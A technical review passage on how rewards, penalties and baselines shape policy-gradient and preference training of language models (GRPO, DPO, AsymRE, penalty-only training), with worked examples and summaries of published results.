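Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −0.2. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards averaged 37.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 25.6% when trained on the correct answers alone. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

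It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the penalties. The runs on correct answers alone used a learning rate five times higher, which could account for part of the difference. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −0.8 made little difference to the average score, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. The score would also change little if the penalty had very little effect, and that comparison has no run with a penalty of zero. The formula as written gives some reason to suspect this, since it uses the probability of the whole response. For 500 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, that probability is below $10^{-48}$, and a penalty proportional to it would be negligible. Applying the formula token by token would avoid this problem.

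In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) also trained models on penalties alone, and they do use token probabilities in their analysis. They differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm, so every logit change has an extra factor of $\pi_a$. Penalising token 3 in the worked example then gives probabilities of 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088, with hardly any squeezing.

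They conclude that a penalty barely affects a token whose probability is already close to 1, which protects basic grammar that appears in a wrong answer. They also conclude that a penalty raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them, and that penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. All three conclusions also hold for the log-probability update if the model learns from its own samples and "raises" refers to logits.

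The extra protection for rare tokens does not carry over to PPO and GRPO, because both algorithms divide the token's new probability by its old one. On the first update after sampling, the two probabilities are equal, so the extra factor cancels and leaves the log-probability update. Zhu and colleagues list only clipping, the KL penalty and the use of advantages as the differences between their loss and these algorithms, but this division is another difference.

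### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The effects of penalties on fixed data first drew wide attention in preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

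where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the loss improves.

Several groups noticed that preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Earlier explanations had pointed to long responses, many training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary, because displacement still occurred when they trained on one prompt with one-token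 answers.

The softmax arithmetic alone cannot explain that result. If the reward and the penalty are equal and apply at the same position, their effects on the other logits cancel. In the worked example, rewarding token 1 and penalising token 3 gives probabilities of 0.829, 0.152 and 0.019, so the preferred token's probability rises.

This happens because of how a network computes its logits. It summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, has another vector $W_v$ for each token $v$, and computes the token's logit as the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the logits of $y^+$ and $y^-$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points the same way.

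An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. The first number measures how affirmative a word is and the second how plain it is, with Yes at (1, 1), No at (−1, 1) and Never at (−2, −1). Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $h$ in the direction (1, 2), which is both plainer and more affirmative, because Never is more negative than No. With a step size of 0.5, the logit of Yes rises by 1.5 and the logit of No by only 0.5, while the logit of Never falls by 2. If No starts with a probability of 0.8 and the other two with 0.1 each, No falls to 0.741 and Yes rises to 0.252.

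Real models showed the same pattern. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and averaged the largest fall in the preferred token's probability over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer No to Never lowered the probability of No from 0.85 to 0.01, and variants of Yes were among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure to Yes lowered Sure from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised Maybe, No and Never. A steep fall is not always harmful. Training the same model to prefer Yes to No lowered Yes from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved mostly to other spellings of the word, such as "yes".

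For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score of how similarly the model represents the two responses. The score is $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$, where $H^+$ is the sum of the vectors $h$ along the preferred response and $H^-$ is the sum along the rejected one. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely, as intended. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

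The most serious failure came in training models to refuse unsafe requests. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over the other. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

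Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a reward for the preferred response itself also prevented it, but refusal rates rose more with the filtered data. A preference dataset therefore needs pairs whose two responses clearly differ, even if that means discarding most of the data.

### Squeezing in whole responses

To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 examples from each of two ordinary preference datasets. Preferred responses, rejected responses, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. As a proxy for the model's most likely response, they took the most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

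Ren and Sutherland's explanation combines the softmax effect with the way a network generalises. In an image classifier, training on a picture of a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" for similar pictures of a 9. Likewise, a penalty on one response lowers the probability of similar responses, but this spillover is too weak to explain such a broad fall. Rejected responses in a fixed dataset often come from another model or from people, so they may already be very unlikely under the current model. Penalising them would concentrate probability on the tokens that are already most likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long preference training.

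*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) later found the same pattern in models trained on preferences between programs, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses also lost probability on test prompts.

DPO shrinks both the reward and the penalty as the gap between the two responses widens relative to the reference policy. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that this reduction is often too weak for rejected responses to which the model already assigns a very low probability.

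As a counterintuitive remedy, Ren and Sutherland trained the model before DPO to imitate both the rejected and the preferred responses, so that the later penalties would fall on text the model was more likely to produce. This made the model slightly worse at first. But after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of the normally trained model 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. After six passes, the figures fell to 67% and 54%.

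Other remedies change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* shrinks the update when the rejected response is already unlikely, and *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the responses to soften the penalty. In *SLIME* (2026), Afanasyev and Iov add a direct reward for the preferred response and a penalty that rises steeply when a token of the rejected response becomes very unlikely. They reason that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing every token in them harms the model's language. They report better results than DPO on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Keeping rejected tokens from becoming very unlikely makes less sense when the aim is to remove dangerous content altogether.

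### From one step to a training run

*SPS* (2026) reports that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning, in models trained with GRPO. But the threshold rule suggests that it should be weaker there than with fixed data. When a model draws a token from its own distribution, the token's expected probability is $S$, so the threshold $S-\pi_a$ averages zero. Penalties on common tokens spread probability and so offset penalties on rare tokens, which concentrate it.

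Measurements over whole training runs support the same conclusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, saved models at intervals during training and collected the finished model's responses. They then used gradients to estimate whether the rewards and the penalties at each earlier stage moved the model towards or away from those responses.

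When Wang and colleagues trained a model only with penalties, the penalties moved it steadily towards its final responses, as the squeezing account would predict. In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved the model towards those responses, while the penalties pushed it away from them throughout. Wang and colleagues think the penalties may keep the model exploring, but acknowledge that moving away from the final responses doesn't show that it finds better ones.

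With DPO, on prompts from a different dataset, the rewards moved the model towards its final responses early in training while the penalties pushed against them. Later in training, their roles reversed. Removing either one while it opposed the other lowered the quality of the finished model, so even penalties that seemed to push the wrong way were useful.

Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalties during training. For DPO, they moved gradually from rewards to penalties. For GRPO, one of their schedules strengthened the penalties as the model solved more problems on every attempt. The adjusted methods scored higher than the standard ones on every reported task, averaged over three runs.

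## How the baseline turns a reward into a penalty

Suppose a policy chooses among three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0. With a baseline of 0, a sample of the middle option has an advantage of +0.7, and the update makes that option more likely. With a baseline of 0.8, the same reward gives an advantage of −0.1, and the update makes the option less likely.

Averaged over everything the current policy might sample, however, the baseline $b$ makes no difference. It enters the expected gradient only through this term:

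$$-b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=-b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=-b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

To show what this average leaves out, suppose the best, middle and worst options have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With the softmax update and a step size of 1, the best option's logit changes as follows.

| Option sampled | Probability | Change with baseline 0 | Change with baseline 0.8 |
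|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| Middle | 0.6 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0 | +0.16 |
| Average | | +0.076 | +0.076 |

With a baseline of 0, three samples in five lower the best option's logit and only the one in five that selects that option raises it, whereas with a baseline of 0.8, every sample raises it a little. A training run uses only a few samples per step, and each step changes the policy that generates the next samples. Two runs whose first steps are the same on average can therefore soon have very different policies. Larger batches weaken this effect by bringing each step closer to the average.

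### Equal noise, different outcomes

Researchers usually justify baselines as a way to reduce noise in the gradient. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested whether baselines affect training only through this noise. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one produce equally noisy gradients. If only noise mattered, training should work equally well with either one.

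The test used the three options above and the natural policy gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) calls this method the prototype of many practical methods, including PPO. In this problem, the natural gradient changes only the sampled option's logit, by the step size times the advantage divided by the option's probability. A rare option's logit therefore changes a lot when the policy samples it. The initial policy chose the worst option 88% of the time and the best option 0.6% of the time.

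Chung and colleagues plotted fifteen runs for each baseline. When the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, the policies quickly settled on a single option, which in some runs was the middle option. Every run ended at the best option when the baseline was 0.5 above, though sometimes more slowly. With the minimum-variance baseline itself, some runs ended at the middle option. The policy's own average reward, a more common choice of baseline, led every run to the best option despite its higher variance.

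A low baseline creates a feedback loop. Almost every sample has a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most samples have a negative advantage, and they say the agent has to "second-guess itself". This can slow learning, but it makes the policy less likely to get stuck.

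They proved that in a problem with two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, a policy trained with the natural gradient and any fixed baseline below 0 has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever. In simulations with a baseline of −1, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck at three increasingly large step sizes. Lowering the minimum-variance baseline by more than 1 can also trap the policy. If that baseline is raised by 1 or more, the policy comes arbitrarily close to always choosing the better option at some point, though they did not prove that it stays there.

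With three options, even the minimum-variance baseline can trap the policy, because it can fall below 0.7 and so reinforce the middle option. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees success, even if its variance is higher. The middle and worst options then always have negative advantages and the best option always has a positive one, so every sample makes the best option more likely. (This holds for the natural gradient. With the ordinary softmax update, penalising the worst option in the table above lowers the best option's probability from 0.20 to 0.18 through the squeezing effect.)

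To choose such a baseline, a designer would already have to know the two highest rewards. Mei and colleagues point out that guessing too high also fails, because a baseline above 1 makes every sampled option less likely, including the best one, and the policy never settles.

Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a longer task. An agent in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms could reach goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms or a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster and often left the agent with a poor policy. At the lowest baseline, the agent ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave better returns, but the agent did not fully converge to the best route.

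### How quickly a policy may commit

Mei and colleagues turned committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that the algorithm samples the same option $a$ at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be its probability after $t$ steps. The committal rate measures how fast the probability of everything else vanishes:

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\left\{\alpha\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\right\}$$

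The committal rate is 1 if the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. The main theorem is that an algorithm is certain to find the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every inferior option.

A calculation shows why the boundary is at $1/t$. Suppose a policy keeps choosing an inferior option, and its chance of trying another is 1/4 at the first step, 1/5 at the next, then 1/6 and so on. The probability that it never tries another option is 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × …, which goes to zero, so it will eventually try one. But if the chance halves each time, from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16, the product levels off at 0.58, so the policy has a 58% chance of never trying another option.

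With positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, while the natural gradient's rate is infinite. A low rate is necessary but not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates the policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off between speed and safety for algorithms that cannot tell in advance which option is best. Such an algorithm can either be guaranteed to find the best option but converge no faster than $1/t$, or converge faster and risk settling on the wrong one. They suggest that this trade-off explains why the same method can succeed with one random seed and fail with another, and why it helps to run several copies and keep the best.

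Members of both teams then worked together on *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which studies the natural gradient with the policy's average reward as its baseline. As the policy starts choosing one option almost every time, its average reward approaches that option's reward, so the advantage of choosing it again shrinks towards zero. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1, and the method becomes certain to find the best option. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the improvement.

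Even when a policy is guaranteed to learn the best option eventually, it can take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the policy initially chose an option worth 0.95 on 88% of its attempts, while the best option was worth 0.97. It took about 8 million steps to stop favoring the worse option. The theory also uses the policy's true average reward, whereas GRPO estimates this average from a few responses.

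### Why a larger penalty can have no effect

GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, so it moves with whatever scores the developer chooses. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an incorrect one −P, and a share $p$ of the group is correct. The average is $p-(1-p)P$, and subtracting it gives the advantages

$$A_{\text{correct}}=(1-p)(1+P),\qquad A_{\text{incorrect}}=-p\,(1+P)$$

The penalty multiplies both advantages by the same factor, $1+P$. Their ratio in size is $(1-p)/p$, which depends only on how many answers were correct. The standard deviation of the scores is $(1+P)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it removes P altogether:

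$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{incorrect}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the advantage is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0, 1 or 100. A developer who raises the penalty from 1 to 100 to make the model more careful gets the same updates.

Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. The factor $1+P$ then remains in the advantages, but it scales the updates from correct and incorrect answers equally, like a higher learning rate. It also reduces the relative weight of any separate penalty for departing from the reference policy. Raising $P$ from 0 to 3 multiplies the advantages by four, so a KL coefficient of 0.04 has the relative weight that 0.01 had before.

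A group of identical scores teaches the model nothing, so on a question that it never gets right, no penalty, however large, changes it.

The size of the penalty cancels out only when there are exactly two reward values and the baseline is computed from the same scores. It matters again if there is a third value, such as a score for declining to answer, or if the baseline is fixed. With a baseline of 0, scores of +1 and −3 push three times as hard against a wrong answer as towards a right one. Developers can also reweight correct and incorrect responses after subtracting the average.

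The choice of comparison group also matters. In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) had a model write four solution strategies for each mathematics problem and then eight responses under each strategy. Some strategies worked much better than others, so a response could be good for its strategy but ordinary among all 32. The researchers moved each response's baseline 30% of the way from the overall average towards its strategy's average, or the same distance in the opposite direction. On most tests, both changes modestly improved on the same training with one shared average, and moving away from the strategy's average usually worked better.

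Ordinary GRPO without strategies is harder to beat. Compared with it, the better version raised pass@16 on all four competitions for one model but lowered pass@1 on all four for the other. Shifts in opposite directions both helped, so it is also hard to tell which rationale for the shifts is right.

Adding a constant $\delta$ to the group average shifts every advantage by $-\delta$. Decugis and colleagues show this for rewards of 1 and 0. If a fraction $p$ of the responses are correct and the baseline is $p+\delta$, a correct response has an advantage of $1-p-\delta$ and an incorrect one $-(p+\delta)$. With 4 of 16 correct and $\delta=-0.1$, these are +0.85 and −0.15 instead of +0.75 and −0.25. The advantages of the correct responses then total +3.4 and those of the incorrect ones −1.8, whereas without the shift they total +3 and −3. If the samples come from the current policy, the shift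 doesn't change the expected update, apart from the small effect of estimating the average from the same group. If they come from an older policy, it changes what the policy learns.

### Learning from an older policy's samples

Large training systems often generate responses with an older copy of the model, because waiting for fresh ones leaves expensive hardware idle. Let $\mu(v)$ be the probability of option $v$ under the policy that produced the data, and $\bar r$ the average reward in those data. Without any correction for the mismatch, the expected change in the option's logit, per unit of step size, is

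$$\mu(v)\,[r(v)-b]-\pi(v)\,[\bar r-b]$$

If the two policies are the same, $b$ drops out as before. Otherwise it stays, and its size relative to the average reward determines the sign of the second term. When the baseline is below the average, this term holds each option back in proportion to its current probability, which prevents any option's probability from growing unchecked. When the baseline is above the average, the term instead gives the largest boost to the option that is already most likely.

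Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues at Meta and New York University prove in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that training behaves differently once the baseline reaches the data's average reward. Their method, AsymRE, trains on old samples using the plain advantage $r-b$ with no further correction. If the baseline is below the average, training converges to a policy whose expected reward is at least as high as that of the policy that produced the data. If the baseline equals the average, the policy typically collapses onto a single response. If the baseline is above the average, the result depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the policy that produced the data.

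Suppose an old policy chose the best, middle and worst of the three options 5%, 75% and 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.575. With a baseline of 0, training on its samples converges to 8.7%, 91.3% and 0%, which raises the average reward to 0.726. If each new policy generates the data for the next round, every round multiplies the odds of the best option against the middle one by 1/0.7, or 1.43, and the best option becomes the more common of the two after eight rounds, counting the first.

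With a baseline of 0.5, which is still below the average, training eliminates the best option in the first round because it was so rare in the data. The average reward rises to 0.7 and can never go higher. In this example, the best option survives only if the baseline is below one third. Arnal and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. But a very low baseline slows learning. At −10, the odds of the best option rise by only about 3% per round.

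Their experiment with 100 options matched the theory. The old policy's average reward was about 0.54, and once the baseline exceeded this, only one option survived. Over 40 rounds of training and resampling, baselines of 0.5 or less ended with better policies than baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, although all of these were below or near the average. With higher baselines, the policy got stuck in the first round and never recovered.

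Arnal and colleagues then trained language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on high-school mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 and −1. They replaced the copy that generated the responses only every 250 training steps. For the baseline, they used the group average plus a shift, written $\delta V$. With negative shifts, training was stable, and accuracy tended to improve as the shift approached zero. With a shift of zero or more, accuracy collapsed on both training and test problems, and it collapsed sooner with larger shifts. All seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with no shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable.

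AsymRE with a shift of −0.1 also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy in these runs, though Arnal and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more tests. The collapse at a shift of zero does not show how GRPO would behave, because GRPO limits the damage from old samples with probability ratios and clipping, which AsymRE leaves out, and because a delay of 250 steps is a severe test.

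Chung and colleagues find that a low baseline makes a policy commit too early when it learns from its own samples, whereas Arnal and colleagues find that a low baseline protects variety when the policy learns from old samples. The effects differ because reinforcement can build on itself in the first case and penalties can in the second. A policy that learns from its own samples produces a reinforced option more often, and so reinforces it again. Old data break this loop, but training on them, as on the fixed datasets used for DPO, keeps penalising responses that the current model has already stopped producing.

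### A lower baseline as imitation

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,[\mu(v)-\pi(v)]$ to the logit change. This is also the update for imitating the old policy's responses regardless of their rewards. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) builds on this identity to show that shifting the baseline by a constant amounts to adding ordinary imitation of the data to the training objective.

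As a side effect, the imitation can turn a penalty into a reward when every answer to a problem is wrong and the model has no correct one to learn from. Suppose all eight answers score −1. The group average is −1, and a shift of −0.1 lowers the baseline to −1.1. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.1, so the update makes all of them slightly more likely.

Cao and colleagues still consider the imitation useful, because a model trained on a fixed set of responses can overrate responses that the data hardly cover, and staying close to the data guards against this. With the shift, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas without it their guarantee requires data that cover what every candidate policy might do. In the proof, the shift shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of prompts, so a hundred times as many prompts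 call for a shift a tenth as large.

These guarantees depend on an added KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, which the original AsymRE lacks. Cao and colleagues show that without such a penalty, or a full correction for the mismatch between the policies, the update would generally change even the best policy. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, training on the old data would reduce how often a policy chose the best option from almost always to 8.7% of the time.

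Papers differ in how they write the shift. Cao and colleagues subtract a positive $\delta$, which matches the original method. Decugis and colleagues add $\delta$, give the recommended value as +0.01, and say the method favours learning from failures. Arnal and colleagues in fact add a negative number, about −0.1, to favour successes.

The alternative is to correct for the mismatch by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This restores the on-policy average, so the baseline cancels again. But the ratio is a product over all the tokens in a response, so it can become extreme when the response is long. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate the update.

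GRPO avoids these extremes by using each token's own ratio. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) argue that this ignores whether the current model would still have written the text before the token. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies the token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it, so a token that the current model has become much less likely to write reduces the weight of every token after it.

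In runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, delaying the use of each batch by two steps caused much lower rewards and severe oscillations with GRPO. CISPO, a method that keeps every token's gradient and caps only the ratios, collapsed even without the delay, so old data cannot be the only source of instability. On models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters trained with delayed data, MinPRO reached higher peak scores on mathematics tests than GRPO, CISPO and two other methods.

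## Language models trained on rewards only, penalties only and unequal mixtures

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and training gives each correct response a weight of $w_+$ and each incorrect one a weight of $-w_-$. Averaged over everything the current policy might write, the update follows

$$w_+\nabla p-w_-\nabla(1-p)=(w_++w_-)\,\nabla p$$

Reward-only training uses weights of 1 and 0, penalty-only training uses 0 and 1, and both give exactly $\nabla p$. An unequal mixture gives a gradient in the same direction. On average, the weights affect only how much each question counts.

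With scores of 1 and 0, reward-only training is equivalent to using a baseline of 0 and penalty-only training to using a baseline of 1, so this is the same cancellation that makes baselines irrelevant on average. The two can still differ in practice, because each step uses only a few responses per question and developers reuse a batch for several updates. On a question that the model always gets right, $\nabla p$ is zero, but reward-only training still reinforces the sampled solutions at the expense of other correct ones. On a question that it always gets wrong, penalty-only training makes the sampled responses less likely without a correct response to move towards. GRPO, by contrast, provides no learning signal on either question.

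### Penalties alone on mathematics models

Zhu and colleagues compared reward-only and penalty-only training on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It wrote 8 responses to each problem, and each response scored +1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. Reward-only training discarded the incorrect responses, and penalty-only training discarded the correct ones. Neither method subtracted the average score, because the remaining scores were identical and the subtraction would have made every advantage zero.

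To measure pass@k, the researchers drew 256 responses to each test problem. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the chance that a random set of $k$ contains at least one correct response is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. They used the MATH test problems and AIME 2025, a much harder American competition. The table gives the results in percent.

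| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties, with rewards at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, slightly more than rewards alone did, although the model never trained on a correct answer. With 256 attempts per problem, the reward-only model failed to solve 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for both the original and penalty-only models. Its score on MATH was already below the original model's at four attempts. The reward-only model's entropy fell quickly during training, while the penalty-only model's stayed close to its starting level.

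The AIME results are weaker evidence. The competition has 30 problems, and the penalty-only model's lead over the original at 256 attempts is two problems. Pass@k also checks only the final answer, which on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. Since 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time, a model whose wrong answers vary more can score slightly higher by luck.

The comparison with GRPO and PPO is also less well controlled than the comparison between rewards and penalties, because Zhu and colleagues gave GRPO and PPO a small KL penalty for departing from the original model. They left it out of the reward-only and penalty-only runs because those worked better without it.

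A second experiment tested whether training could bring out an ability that the model already had. Qwen3-4B can either reason at length before it answers or skip this "thinking" stage. With thinking, it solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off. Penalty-only training and GRPO nearly matched that score, reaching 94.0% and 93.9%. Reward-only training brought no improvement, and it lowered pass@k on MATH and an easier competition. They argue that reward-only training reinforces whatever the model currently does most, even if the model is capable of something better.

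Training on penalties alone worked at first, but performance declined noticeably over hundreds of updates. Keeping the rewards at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline and gave the best overall results in the table, though only by small margins. For scores of 1 and 0, this mixture corresponds to a baseline of 0.91.

### The starting model matters

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and extended it to two other starting models. Qwen3-8B-Base had only general pretraining, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. As a baseline, the study trained each model on both kinds of response with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in probability and skips questions on which all responses score the same.

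Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards alone or penalties alone improved it, but less than training on both. Penalty-only training matched DAPO on pass@32. For the distilled model, training on either alone damaged its existing reasoning ability, and only training on both improved it steadily.

Qwen3-8B-Base failed in different ways when trained with rewards only and with penalties only. With rewards only, its score dropped sharply and then recovered, but it had stopped reasoning step by step and was guessing the answer directly. With penalties only, its score went up and down without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled text. Its accuracy stayed below 10% on most problems from two years of the AIME. The study's explanation is that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common.

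Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of penalties to strong prior knowledge, since a penalty moves probability to alternatives that the model already finds plausible. This explanation fits the failure of Qwen3-8B-Base, but not the damage to the distilled model, which was the best reasoner of the three. Heavier reuse of responses may partly explain that damage. Zhu and colleagues made 4 updates from each batch of responses, whereas the later study made 16, so many of its updates used responses from an outdated policy. Arnal and colleagues' experiments with AsymRE showed that too high a baseline is dangerous when responses come from an outdated policy, and penalty-only training has the highest baseline possible for scores of 1 and 0.

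The software adds a further mismatch because developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Responses are therefore slightly off-policy even when they come from the newest model. Training on incorrect responses widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities, and giving those responses more weight widened it further.

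The researchers also counted short word sequences in the responses. Reward-only training produced the most sequences that had appeared in earlier correct answers, and penalty-only training produced the most that had never appeared before. They call the second measure "discovery", but garbled text would also score highly on it, so a measure like pass@k is needed to show that the changes in a model's output are useful.

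To find a better mixture, the researchers multiplied the advantages for either rewards or penalties by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other side unchanged. Only the ratio between the two made much difference. Doubling the rewards, for example, had nearly the same effect as halving the penalties. This is expected because their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any scaling applied to both sides. A reward-to-penalty ratio of 0.5 gave the best results on validation problems, but they tested this only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had done best in one-sided training.

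There is better evidence that some reward is enough to stabilise the other models. When the study trained all three models with Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, they averaged 37.4%, 45.3% and 60.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 36.3%, 44.1% and 60.1% with DAPO. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had produced nonsense when trained on penalties alone, did well when training also included rewards, even though penalties outweighed them. The gains of about one point are small, and each method's score came from the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score.

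### Weighting individual tokens

Giving every token in a response the same weight is crude, because penalizing a likely token has a different effect from penalizing an unlikely one. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* tested this by multiplying or dividing the advantages of the most or least likely 20% of tokens by five.

| Tokens with more weight | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| Likely tokens in correct responses | Falls faster |
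| Unlikely tokens in correct responses | Rises |
| Likely tokens in incorrect responses | Rises |
| Unlikely tokens in incorrect responses | Falls |

All four effects agree with the softmax update. The earlier three-token example showed both effects of penalties, and rewarding its least likely token would raise entropy from 0.90 to 1.08. So a reward can raise a policy's entropy and a penalty can lower it. This is easy to miss when an experiment gives every token in a response the same weight.

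The study's own method, A3PO, gives extra weight to the two kinds of token that raise entropy: unlikely ones in correct responses and likely ones in incorrect responses. It doubles their advantages at first, then gradually reduces the extra weight to zero over 200 steps. A3PO's average score over five benchmarks was 40.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 36.3% for DAPO. The averages were 48.7% and 44.1% on Qwen3-8B-Base, and 63.4% and 60.1% on the distilled model.

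The two halves of the method contributed equally. On three mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, the full method averaged 53.2%. Removing the extra weight from either the correct or the incorrect responses lowered the average to 50.8%, and removing it from both lowered it to 48.3%. When the extra weight never faded, the average was 51.8%. The gain therefore came from applying rewards and penalties where each leaves the model more options, not from favouring penalties over rewards.

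### Responses the model did not sample

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, argue that the balance in GRPO itself limits exploration. They treat each complete response $b$ as one option in a softmax, with a logit $h_b$ and a probability $\pi_b$. With a step size of $\eta$ and distinct responses, the updates from all the sampled responses add up to

$$\Delta h_b=\eta\left[\mathbf{1}\{b\text{ sampled}\}\,A_b-C\,\pi_b\right],\qquad C=\sum_{k\text{ sampled}}A_k$$

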